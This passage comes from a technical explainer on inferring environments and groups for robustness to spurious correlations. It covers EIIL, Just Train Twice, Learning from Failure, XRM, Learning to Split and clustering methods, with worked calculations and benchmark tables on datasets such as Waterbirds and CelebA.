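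The search also has no poor local optimum. The gradient for qᵢ is 2(g₁ − g₂)cᵢ/N, so from the first step all the mistakes move towards one environment and all the correct predictions towards the other. The random start only determines which group goes to which environment. The 10,000 steps of Adam therefore seem unnecessary, because comparing predictions with labels gives the same answer immediately.

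The derivation depends on two details that vary within the published paper:

- **The square.** The main text and the pseudocode add the absolute sizes of the derivatives, while the appendix squares them. If g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, their absolute sizes add up to |G| whatever the probabilities are, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls. This can happen at a random start if the reference model is overconfident or underconfident on the data as a whole.
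- **The divisor.** The algorithm divides by N, while the proof in the appendix divides by the size of each environment. With the appendix's version, a very small environment can win. An example misclassified with a logit of 5 has a derivative of about 4.97, so putting it alone in an environment contributes 24.7 to the penalty. A large group of milder mistakes would score far lower, although it is much more informative.

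A reference model that has memorised its training set makes no mistakes on it, so the optimal partition puts every example in the same environment. Even a model that makes a few mistakes may produce an environment too small to interpret. This is one reason the choice of reference model matters.

### The binned shortcut

Creager and colleagues also give a faster method that needs no gradients. It sorts the examples into bins by score and, within each bin, puts the positives in one environment and the negatives in the other. The share of positives in each bin is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, which maximizes the binned gap.

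This rule leaves open which environment should receive the positives in each bin, and the choice matters a great deal. The colour-only classifier has two bins, one for red images and one for green:

| Choice | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction in both bins | All 25,000 images with label 1 | All 25,000 images with label 0 |
| Opposite directions | 42,500 images whose colour matches the label | 7,500 images whose colour does not |

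Both choices give a gap of 1. The first splits the examples by label alone, which is the result of following the paper's main text literally. The second separates correct predictions from wrong ones. With ten bins, 2⁹ = 512 different partitions reach the maximum gap, and most of them don't correspond to anything recognisable.

When a model is so confident that only two bins contain any examples, the choice reduces to the two rows above, so binning can turn into error splitting. Creager and colleagues report that this happened on Coloured MNIST, and consistently on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. Because the gradient search was also slow on CivilComments' 269,038 training examples, they dropped the bins there and split the examples directly by whether the reference model was right. They note that *Just Train Twice* (2021), developed independently, begins with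 the same split.

Their comparisons agree with the derivation above. On CivilComments, the gradient search did not improve on error splitting. On Coloured MNIST, test accuracy after retraining was 68.4% with the gradient search's partition and 69.0% with the one from error splitting. We would expect similar results if both methods approximate the same split.

### Does a larger penalty mean a larger gap?

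Creager and colleagues claim that an assignment that maximises the softened penalty also maximises the violation of the invariance constraint. Their proof uses the split by label as the assignment that does both. But the split by label does not maximise the penalty that the algorithm actually computes, since the table above shows that this penalty is zero for the colour-only classifier. This short calculation is not in the paper.

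The environment with label 1 contains 21,250 red images, each with a derivative of −0.260, and 3,750 green images, each with a derivative of +1.474. The red images contribute about −5,529 and the green images about +5,529, so the total is zero. The total is also zero in the environment with label 0. But the gap is 1, because all images of each color are positive in the first environment and negative in the second.

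The error enters when the proof introduces bins. It replaces the square of a sum over all examples with a sum of squares, one for each bin:

$$\sum_b s_b^2\Big[(\hat y_b-\bar y_{b,1})^2+(\hat y_b-\bar y_{b,2})^2\Big]$$

Here s_b and ŷ_b are the logit and prediction in bin b, and the two averages are the shares of positives in each environment. Squaring each bin separately prevents a negative derivative on red images from cancelling a positive one on green images. For the colour-only classifier, the binned objective has the same value whether the data are split by label or by colour agreement, but the original penalty is zero for one split and at its maximum for the other. The published equivalence therefore applies to the binned objective, which has several optima, as noted in a footnote in the paper.

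Even for the binned objective, the proof holds only if the model is roughly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 in a bin where only 10% of the examples are positive. Separating the labels gives squared distances of 0.01 and 0.81, a total of 0.82. Two environments with 10% positives each give 0.64 twice, a total of 1.28, so the penalty is higher for a partition with no gap between the environments. This is a smaller problem in practice because a network trained by ERM is usually not this badly calibrated on its training data.

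The mismatch helps the method because the penalty can identify which feature dominates a model's predictions when the gap cannot. The most accurate model of the pooled Coloured MNIST data, which has four separate scores, has a gap of 1 whether the data are split by colour agreement, shape agreement or label. With division by N, its penalty is 0.043 for colour agreement, 0.006 for shape agreement and 0 for the label. The model's decisions follow colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so its errors are the colour mismatches.

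### The split by label alone

Splitting by label gives a gap of 1 for every predictor that has both positives and negatives at each of its scores, even one that ignores its input. We therefore can't tell from the gap what the model has learned, and inspecting the environments would only reveal the label.

Such a partition is also useless for training with IRMv1. The calibrated colour classifier has a derivative of zero in both environments, and so does the calibrated shape classifier, because shape matches the label 75% of the time within each class. The penalty is therefore zero for both, and IRMv1 favours the colour classifier because its average loss is lower. GroupDRO can still benefit from the partition, since it raises the weight of whichever class has the higher loss.

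On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to select the reference model's settings and ended up with a constant classifier. Such a classifier misclassifies every example of one class and no others, so splitting the data by error meant splitting it by label. They state that the result is equivalent to GroupDRO with the class label as the environment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but this gain is not evidence that environment inference found comments about particular identity groups. Anyone using the method should compare the inferred environments with the labels before looking for another explanation.

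### Other ways to set up the search

**Number of environments.** Creager and colleagues use two environments. With their objective, a third would stay empty at the optimum, because dividing the mistakes between two environments lowers the sum of squares. For the colour-only classifier, keeping the mismatched images together contributes 0.22² ≈ 0.049, while splitting them into equal halves contributes 2 × 0.11² ≈ 0.024. Finding more than two groups requires a different objective, such as the one in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), where a network estimates the probability of each environment from an example and its label.

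The search can learn a separate environment probability for each example, or it can learn a function that computes the probability from the example's input and label. Separate probabilities allow any partition, including one that isolates mislabelled examples, and they provide no way to assign a new example to an environment. A function can assign new examples, and limiting its flexibility makes it harder to fit unusual individual examples. Creager and colleagues leave this option to future work, although they observe that a learned weighting function helps a related fairness method avoid overfitting to noisy outliers.

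A function that assigns examples to environments can still split them by label if the label is one of its inputs. *ZIN* (2022) instead computes the partition from additional information about each example. It measures the violation by fitting a separate classifier in each environment and comparing it with the shared one. If examples could be assigned to environments without restriction, this measure would also favour the split by label, because a classifier in a one-class environment can reach zero loss by always giving the same answer.

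**Sequential or joint optimisation.** EIIL finishes searching for the partition before it trains the new model. *ZIN* criticises this because the partition depends entirely on the given reference model and the two stages cannot improve each other. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between the two stages, as in the training of generative adversarial networks, but found no benefit. They also consider alternating conceptually difficult, because the final model should be invariant across all the environments found along the way, not just the latest ones. In his thesis, Creager adds that early attempts to run EIIL repeatedly were unstable, but that Mishra and Liu made an iterative version work in 2022.

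Methods that update the partition and the model together need to deal with poor environments early in training. The multi-head method weights each environment's loss in proportion to its confidence, the average probability that its examples belong there. Two environments with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. *ProME* (2026) treats the timing of updates as a setting of the algorithm. According to the paper, a mismatch between the environments and the model's representation can persist for the rest of training. *ProME* takes its partition from a checkpoint of a training run, then continues the same run on that partition.

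These arguments are mainly about how to train a better model. To diagnose an existing model, it helps to use it as the fixed reference model, because the partition then describes its errors. With joint optimisation the model keeps changing, so a feature that separates the final environments may have played no part in the original model's predictions.

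## Choosing the reference model

The partition can only reveal shortcuts that affect the reference model's logits. The right reference depends on the purpose. In an audit, the reference is the audited model itself, so if that model does not rely on colour, the partition should show no trace of colour. For finding shortcuts in a dataset or creating environments for retraining, the reference should rely on the shortcut and as little else as possible, so a less capable model is often better.

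### Auditing a given model

Memorisation is the main obstacle to an audit. Creager and colleagues' ERM network reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds, so the search has no mistakes to separate. An auditor can use held-out images instead, but images that break the shortcut are rare there too. Among 1,200 held-out images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, about 60 would show a bird on the wrong background, and only 14 of those would be waterbirds.

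The training images may be usable with a different signal. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) argues that a network classifies typical images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions on them more fragile. The test blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the images in each mismatched group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Matching images still made up 293 of the 462 flagged images because they are much more common. Retraining with equal proportions of flagged and unflagged images in each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These results come from one run on one dataset with one blur setting. Blurring also removes the bird's fine detail but keeps the background's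 colours, so the test may work less well when the shortcut is a fine texture.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also works on a frozen model without bias labels. Its correction at prediction time raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair. Methods that retrain with group labels do much better, but an auditor often has neither the labels nor permission to change the model.

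### Varying the label noise

For the other purpose, finding shortcuts in a dataset, Creager and colleagues tested how much the reference matters. They varied the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, normally 25%. Colour follows the label after the flip, so it remains 85% accurate on the pooled training data, while shape becomes more accurate as the flips become rarer. The reference was an ERM network trained on each version, and IRMv1 then used the inferred environments:

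| Flipped labels | Test accuracy with inferred environments |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | Equal to or better than with the supplied environments |
| 10% to 20% | Worse than with the supplied environments, better than ERM |
| Below 10% | Poor, although ERM does well |

The failure in the last row happens because the optimal partition separates correct predictions from mistakes. With 5% of labels flipped, shape is 95% accurate and outweighs colour whenever the two disagree. An ideal classifier's mistakes are then the 2,500 images with flipped labels, so the search splits the images by whether shape agrees with the label. Colour looks invariant under that split and shape does not, so the IRMv1 penalty favours discarding shape and keeping colour.

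An ideal classifier would switch from colour to shape at a flip rate of 15%, where the two are equally accurate. The more gradual change in the experiment suggests that trained networks rely on both around that point.

Creager and colleagues confirmed the explanation with a hand-coded reference that predicts from colour alone. This reference worked well at every noise level, but at the standard 25% it led to 68.0% test accuracy, no better than the 68.4% from the ERM reference. A perfectly biased reference therefore doesn't help when ordinary training already follows colour closely enough.

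### Mixing in the causal feature

A regression experiment by Creager and colleagues varies the reference directly. The data follow the same chain as in Arjovsky and colleagues' causal example, from a cause v to the target y to an effect z:

$$v\sim\mathcal N(0,25),\qquad y=v+\mathcal N(0,e^2),\qquad z=y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The noise level e differs between the supplied environments. The correct solution gives v a weight of 1 and z a weight of 0, and the table shows the squared error of the learned weights, averaged over five runs:

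| Method | Environments | Error for v | Error for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Invariant causal prediction, an older method that selects features by statistical tests | Supplied | 1.000 | 0.756 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Supplied | 0.666 | 0.644 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Inferred with the ERM reference | 0.148 | 0.145 |

The best pooled predictor gives z some weight k and v the remaining 1 − k, so both of its errors equal k². ERM's errors imply that k is about 0.91, so ERM is a strongly biased reference model. The inferred environments reduced the errors by more than three quarters compared with the supplied ones, but not reliably, because the standard deviations across runs (0.185 and 0.177) are larger than the average errors.

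Creager and colleagues then replaced the ERM reference with a hand-built mixture, ranging from purely causal (α = 0) to purely spurious (α = 1). Environment inference gave good results only for high α, for a reason similar to the one in the label-noise experiment. With squared error, each example's derivative is 2(ŷ − y)ŷ, so the search separates predictions that are too large in magnitude from those that are too small. If the reference predicts from z, this split follows the noise between y and z, which makes z unstable across the environments and leaves v almost unaffected. If it predicts from v, the split follows the noise between v and y, and the causal feature looks unstable instead.

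### How biased the reference needs to be

A theorem in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) makes it possible to put numbers on this for classification. Suppose a reference follows the shortcut except with probability ε, and the shortcut gives the wrong label for a share π of the examples. The reference then misclassifies a share ε of the examples that fit the shortcut and 1 − ε of the exceptions. By Bayes' theorem, the share of exceptions among its mistakes is

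$$P(\text{exception}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\pi)\varepsilon}$$

In Waterbirds, π is 5%. Exceptions make up 84% of the mistakes if ε is 1%, half if it is 5%, and about a third if it is 10%. When exceptions are rare, the reference model therefore has to be very consistent for most of its mistakes to be exceptions.

Real references are less tidy than this model. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a network for a limited time, collect its mistakes on the training set, and train a second network that gives those examples more weight. On Waterbirds the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. From the published rates one can reconstruct a set of roughly 257 images:

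| Group | Approximate number among the mistakes | Number in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 3,498 |

More than half of the mistakes are birds on their usual background. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Including the waterbirds on water helped retraining, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But they also make the mistakes harder to interpret. About 72% of the mistakes are waterbirds, so someone looking through them might notice the class before the backgrounds.

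### Making a reference more biased

The most common approach is to stop training the reference model early. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tracked the training loss separately for examples that fit a shortcut and examples that contradict it. The loss on the first group fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on the second rose at first and fell only later. A network stopped in between has learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained their reference model for one epoch (one pass over the data) and found that longer training gave worse results. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues got good results on the same dataset with 40 to 60 epochs, and worse results with fewer or more. The training set-ups differed, so a stopping point that works in one may not work in another.

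Limiting capacity serves the same purpose. A network with few parameters can memorise fewer exceptions, and strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. Pezeshki and colleagues list published methods that use each approach. The heavily penalised ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues might have made a good reference model despite its low worst-group accuracy of 21.3%.

Another option is to change the loss. Nam and colleagues trained their biased network with generalised cross-entropy:

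$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label, θ stands for its weights, and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy (CE). With q = 0.7, an example whose correct label has probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its CE gradient, one at 0.1 keeps 20%, and one at 0.01 keeps 4%. Once the network has learned a shortcut, the examples that contradict it therefore do little to correct it.

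Frustratingly easy environment discovery (FEED) combines this loss with a changing training set. It splits the data randomly into two halves and trains the reference on only one of them. After every epoch, it moves examples whose labels match the reference's predictions into that half and the others out, so the reference trains on increasingly biased data and has little chance to memorise exceptions. On Coloured MNIST, this produced the exact colour-agreement split, even with only 10% of labels flipped, a setting where an ordinary network relies on shape. On Waterbirds, the exceptions included 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and most of the other six had backgrounds resembling water. But the exceptions also included 195 waterbirds on water, so the rarity of the class affects this method too.

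Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, give every training example its own trainable variable bᵢ and add it to the network's output during training, so the loss becomes ℓ(f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ). The variable can fit the label of a difficult example, so the network learns less from it. After training, they remove the variables and collect the examples the network misclassifies. A larger λ strengthens the effect, but if λ is too large, the variables would fit the labels without the network.

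All these techniques strengthen whichever feature is easy to learn, which may not be the shortcut. In a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST, Nam and colleagues found that a correlated colour reduced accuracy at recognising digits from 96.4% to 50.3%. When they made colour the target and the digit the misleading feature, accuracy hardly changed (100.0% against 99.97%). If a shortcut is harder to learn than the real feature, this kind of reference would therefore miss the shortcut and point to the real feature instead.

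More recent methods mostly refine the same idea:

- *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains the reference on generated images that reproduce the bias and then applies it to the real ones, whose labels it has had no direct chance to memorise. It counts a mistake as an exception only if the loss is also well above average.
- *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares a deliberately biased model with an ERM reference. The biased model found the worst-performing group with higher precision and higher recall.
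- *CO-VADA* (2025), which deals with emotion recognition in speech, uses a class-balanced form of generalised cross-entropy and ranks examples by loss within each emotion. Ranking within classes prevents the partition from turning into a split by label. Its stopping rule is still informal, since training ends once the model reaches "moderate performance".

### Tuning without group labels

Each technique adds a setting, such as the stopping epoch, the weight penalty, q or λ. Researchers usually choose it by running the whole procedure for several values and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. That requires validation examples labelled with the very groups the method is meant to discover. Pezeshki and colleagues compiled worst-group accuracies with and without such labels:

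| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 53.0% |

In the same comparison, ordinary ERM without group labels reached 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA. Without labels, EIIL did worse than ERM on both datasets, and all three methods did worse than ERM on CelebA.

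The exact size of the loss is uncertain because it depends on what replaces the group labels. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned for average validation accuracy, their method fell further, to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. This tuning tended to select longer training and weaker regularisation, which are the wrong choices for a biased reference.

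Very few labels are enough to avoid most of this loss. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, only about 13 of which would be waterbirds on land. With half as many images, it fell to 76.0%. But anyone who can label the groups already knows the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues add that such a set is better used to retrain a network's last layer directly. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* collects figures that support this. Last-layer retraining with group-labelled validation data reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice.

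Published comparisons can hide this dependence. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including for methods that train without group labels. This compares the methods fairly, but it does not show how they perform when nobody knows the groups.

Using inferred groups for the validation set is risky too. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), selecting a model with automatically inferred labels on the Follicles dataset worked about as well as picking one at random. Methods with few settings were less affected, because when fewer configurations are tried, it is less likely that one fits the few validation examples by luck. For the same reason, it seems wise to compare only a few candidate reference models.

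Li and colleagues propose a criterion that needs only class labels. They stop the final training when the accuracies of the classes are closest together. If the accuracies of all groups lie within some distance of each other, those of the classes must as well. Pezeshki and colleagues list the method at 89.1% on Waterbirds and 80.1% on CelebA without group labels, far above the three methods in the table. (XRM, their own method, reached 88.1% and 89.1%.)

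However, equal class accuracies do not imply equal group accuracies. A colour-only classifier on Coloured MNIST is 85% accurate for both labels, and a background-only classifier on the Waterbirds training set is 95% accurate for both kinds of bird. Both classifiers rely entirely on the shortcut, yet their class differences are almost zero. The criterion has worked for the final models that Li and colleagues tested, but a model chosen with it can still rely on the shortcut, and it was not designed for choosing the reference.

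Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of shift one expects at test time, and choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on it. This requires no group labels. For example, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background would fall from 95% to 50% on validation images that split each kind of bird evenly between land and water. Memorisation also lowers accuracy on new data, so a fair test compares accuracy on the shifted data with accuracy on held-out data from the original source.

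### Signs of an unsuitable reference

Some problems are visible before anyone interprets the partition:

- The reference makes almost no mistakes on the data it is supposed to split. It has probably memorised them, and needs a shorter training run, a stronger penalty or held-out data.
- Nearly all its mistakes belong to one class. The partition is then close to a split by label, as with the constant classifier on CivilComments. A class-balanced loss or a ranking within each class may help.
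- Its accuracy hardly changes on data from another source. It may have learned the invariant feature, in which case retraining on its partition could do harm, as in the experiment with few flipped labels.
- Its mistakes change substantially after another epoch or with a new random seed. Pezeshki and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 79% to 68% if training does not stop at the right moment, so an unstable set of mistakes deserves suspicion.

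The loss curves are another check. Nam and colleagues found that when the bias did no harm, the curves for examples that fit the bias and examples that contradicted it were almost indistinguishable. They knew which examples belonged to each group. Without that information, one can still look for individual examples whose loss rises while the average falls. If there are none, early stopping is unlikely to isolate a shortcut. Any that do appear may be mislabelled images, which networks also tend to learn late.

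## Splitting by held-out mistakes and other signals

One can test each image on a model that never trained on it, rather than restrict a reference model so that it cannot memorise exceptions. The model cannot have memorised the image's label, so if it has learned a shortcut from other images, it will tend to misclassify an image that contradicts the shortcut. Several methods build their partition from these held-out mistakes. Others use different signals, such as whether blurring an image changes the prediction. Unlike EIIL, none of these methods maximises an invariance penalty.

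### Mistakes across environments

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, start from data that already have environment labels. They train one classifier in each environment and apply it to all the other environments. If a feature predicts the label better in environment 1 than in environment 2, a classifier from environment 1 relies on it too heavily and makes mistakes in environment 2. They treat these mistakes as evidence of a shortcut, so they split each environment into correctly and incorrectly classified examples and train the final model on all the resulting groups with GroupDRO.

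Their toy example shows why this helps. A stable feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments. An unstable feature always matches the label in environment 1 and matches it 90% of the time in environment 2. A classifier trained in environment 1 copies the unstable feature, so in environment 2 it is wrong wherever that feature disagrees with the label. The correlation between the unstable feature and the label is therefore +1 among the correct predictions and −1 among the mistakes. Mixing the two groups equally brings the correlation to zero, so only the stable feature remains useful. The right proportions are unknown in real data, but GroupDRO's worst-case loss covers every mixture.

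On Coloured MNIST, the method would increase the weak contrast between the supplied environments. An ideal classifier trained on either environment follows colour. Applied to the other environment, it would separate images whose colour matches their label from those whose colour does not. This would give 20,000 matching and 5,000 mismatched images in one environment, and 22,500 and 2,500 in the other. Combining the matching groups and the mismatched groups gives the split by colour agreement. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the method was 23.85 percentage points more accurate than invariant risk minimisation on synthetic environments. On natural environments, its average worst-group accuracy was 12.41 points higher.

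### XRM

XRM (cross-risk minimisation) needs no environment labels. Pezeshki and colleagues divide the training images into two random halves and train a network, called a twin, on each half. Every training image then has one twin that did not train on it, and they treat a confident mistake by that twin on the image as evidence of a shortcut.

Random halves alone are not enough. Each half of Waterbirds contains about 28 waterbirds on land, from which a twin can learn that land does not always mean landbird. Pezeshki and colleagues expect ordinary twins to classify about half of the exceptions correctly, which would leave exceptions in both environments. They therefore make the twins more biased by changing labels during training. At every step, the label of each image changes to the class predicted by the other half's twin, with probability

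$$\Big(p-\frac1C\Big)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

where p is the probability that twin gives to its predicted class and C is the number of classes. With two classes, this is 2p − 1.

For example, take a waterbird on land in twin A's half. Twin B, which has never trained on the image, predicts "landbird" with probability 0.9. The label then changes to "landbird" with probability (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8. If the label changes, twin A trains on the image as a landbird, which strengthens its association between land and landbirds. That makes twin A more likely to misclassify the waterbirds on land in twin B's half, and so to change their labels too. If twin B had correctly predicted "waterbird", the label would have stayed the same.

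At the start of training, p is close to 0.5 and few labels change. But the draw repeats at every step, so if a prediction later stays at 0.9, the probability that the original label remains after three steps is only 0.2³ = 0.008. Even a mistake with p = 0.55 has a 0.88 probability of changing the label within 20 steps. Confidence therefore mostly affects how soon a label changes, and a persistent mistake will almost certainly change it eventually. A label can also change back if the other twin's prediction does.

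The whole procedure is short:

```
put each training image in half A or half B at random
keep a copy of the original labels

repeat until training converges:
    update twin A on half A and twin B on half B,
        using the current labels and giving each class equal weight
    for each training image:
        guess, p = predicted class and its probability,
            from the twin that does not train on this image
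        with probability (p - 1/C) * C/(C - 1):
            current label = guess

for each training or validation image:
    environment = 1 if either twin disagrees with the original label
    environment = 0 otherwise
```

The last step applies the cross-mistake rule, including to the validation images, which neither twin trained on. Combining the two environments with the class label gives four groups for Waterbirds. The rule has to compare the twins' predictions with the original labels, because the twins have learned to predict the changed ones. The program in the paper's appendix overwrites the training labels before making this comparison, so anyone copying it needs to save the originals first.

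Pezeshki and colleagues also choose XRM's settings without group labels. They try ten combinations and keep the one that leaves the most labels changed at the end of training. They discard runs in which the twins misclassify every image of one class, because those runs would split the data by label. On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels was closely related to the final worst-group accuracy, and nearly all the changes affected birds on the wrong background.

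An experiment with composite images confirms that the XRM twins become more biased. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. The clothing determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 99% of training images. An ordinary network relied mostly on the digit but partly on the clothing, while the twins relied almost entirely on the digit. GroupDRO reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with the groups found by XRM and 85.3% with the true groups, while ERM reached 50.7%.

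### XRM's benchmark results

The main experiment compares GroupDRO models trained with different groups by their worst-group accuracy on the human-labelled groups, averaged over ten runs. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
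|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

(The paper's text gives 80.6% for the human groups, but its four results average 80.5%.) XRM thus recovers almost all the benefit of human annotation in this setting, including for tuning.

The results depend on the training method used after the split. Subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, reached 77.7% on Waterbirds with XRM groups and 87.1% with human-labeled groups. On CivilComments, it reached 44.6% with XRM groups, compared with 71.1% with human-labeled groups and 65.4% with class labels alone. Subsampling can also do poorly with human-labeled groups. On MultiNLI, it averaged 52.4% with them and 72.0% with XRM groups.

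XRM is also not always the best method when group labels are unavailable. The bias-amplification method of Li, Liu and Hu did slightly better on Waterbirds and much better on CivilComments (79.3% against 72.2%). On DomainNet, which has images in six styles and 345 classes, average accuracy was 35.9% with XRM environments, 42.0% with human-annotated environments and 31.7% with ERM. XRM does harm when the invariant feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, as in some variants of Coloured MNIST.

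### Learning to Split

XRM splits the data at random and looks at the mistakes. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, instead search for a split where a model trained on the training part fails on the test part. They treat the drop in accuracy between the two parts as evidence of a shortcut. They prefer this drop to mistakes on training data because a model that is too weak does badly on both parts and produces no drop.

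The method has two networks. The Splitter takes an image and its label and outputs the probability that the example belongs in the training part. The Predictor is an ordinary classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The Splitter divides the data, starting from a random split.
2. A fresh Predictor trains on the training part, with a third of it set aside to decide when to stop.
3. The Predictor classifies the test part.
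4. The Splitter learns to move the correctly classified test examples into the training part and leave the mistakes where they are.

Restarting the Predictor each round prevents it from retaining information about examples from earlier training parts. The Splitter is a function of the image and label, so it treats similar examples similarly. This lets it move exceptions out of the training part too, even though the Predictor's correctness gives no signal there.

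Two trivial solutions would defeat the search. A tiny training part makes any model fail, and so does a training part with only one class. The Splitter's loss therefore has two penalty terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L^{\text{gap}}+\Omega_1+\Omega_2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the Splitter's decisions and the Predictor's correctness. Ω₁ grows as the training part's share of the data moves away from 75%, and Ω₂ grows as the label mix in either part moves away from that of the whole dataset. Ω₂ discourages splitting by label, which the group sufficiency gap allows.

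On MultiNLI, test accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the learned split. Sentences with negation words were mostly contradictions in the learned training part but mostly not in the test part. In Tox21, a dataset of chemical compounds, the split also reflected a property the method had no access to, activity in a test called ATAD5. The training part received 58% of the compounds active in the target test, but only 17% of those also active in ATAD5.

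The assumed 75% matters more than it may seem. Bao and Barzilay base it on work by Centola and colleagues about tipping points in social conventions, which has no obvious bearing on image datasets. A calculation for Coloured MNIST, which is not in their paper, shows the risk. Two possible test parts each contain a quarter of the 50,000 images and satisfy the label constraint:

| Test part | Best rule in the training part | Its training accuracy | Its test accuracy |
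|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,500 colour mismatches and 5,000 matching images | Colour | 100% | 40% |
| All 12,500 images whose shape disagrees with the label | Shape | 100% | 0% |

The split by shape produces the larger drop, so a perfect search would expose the invariant feature. If the test part contained only 15% of the images, the split by colour would produce the larger drop, from 100% to 0%, because some shape mismatches would have to stay in the training part. The actual search might still find the split by colour, since the first Predictor trains on a random split and mostly relies on colour.

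With GroupDRO and no group labels, Learning to Split reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result had an unusual advantage because the search used the training and validation images together. The validation set places each kind of bird equally on both backgrounds, so combining the sets raises the share of birds on the wrong background from 5% to about 14%.

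Learning to Split usually needs up to 50 rounds of search. Pezeshki and colleagues found that it took about 20 hours on Waterbirds, compared with 10 minutes for XRM on the same type of GPU. Part of the difference is that for XRM they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, while Learning to Split fine-tunes the whole network in every round. They also found that worst-group accuracy varied by up to 7 points in either direction, depending on the assumed size ratio and the stopping rule.

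Bao and Barzilay also tested a simple alternative for when the validation images have group labels. They trained a classifier on those images to recognise the background, then used its predictions to group the training set. This reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which uses the same labels only for tuning.

### Clustering

Clustering methods group examples without first collecting mistakes. Heterogeneous risk minimisation, which Liu, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, clusters examples by the relation between their label and the features currently classed as unstable. In Coloured MNIST, the clusters would ideally separate images where red means 1 from those where red means 0. The method then uses the clusters as environments to find stable features, updates the set of unstable ones and repeats. If a feature's relation to the label differs between clusters,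 that is evidence that the feature is a shortcut.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use an image's position in a trained network's feature space. They average the features of each class and flag any image that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. A waterbird on land, for example, may lie closer to the average landbird because of its background. Their method, NSF (neutralising spurious features), then estimates each class's average without the shortcut by giving the flagged and unflagged groups equal weight. Finally, it rescales the features towards these corrected averages and retrains the classifier.

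A simplified model shows when this works. Each image has a core feature, equal to +1 or −1 according to its label, and a shortcut feature of size B that has the same sign with probability ρ. The class averages are then 1 and −1 on the core feature, and (2ρ − 1)B and −(2ρ − 1)B on the shortcut. An exception lies closer to the wrong average exactly when

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

B has to exceed only 1.05 if the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, but 2.24 if it agrees 60% of the time, so the method can miss weak shortcuts. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

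NSF reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, and needed only seconds of computation after ordinary training. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, while GroupDRO reached 74.5% using group labels. However, NSF learns its rescaling from validation data, which have balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds. The published comparison lists Just Train Twice, at 86.7%, as a method that does not use validation group labels, but that figure depends on them.

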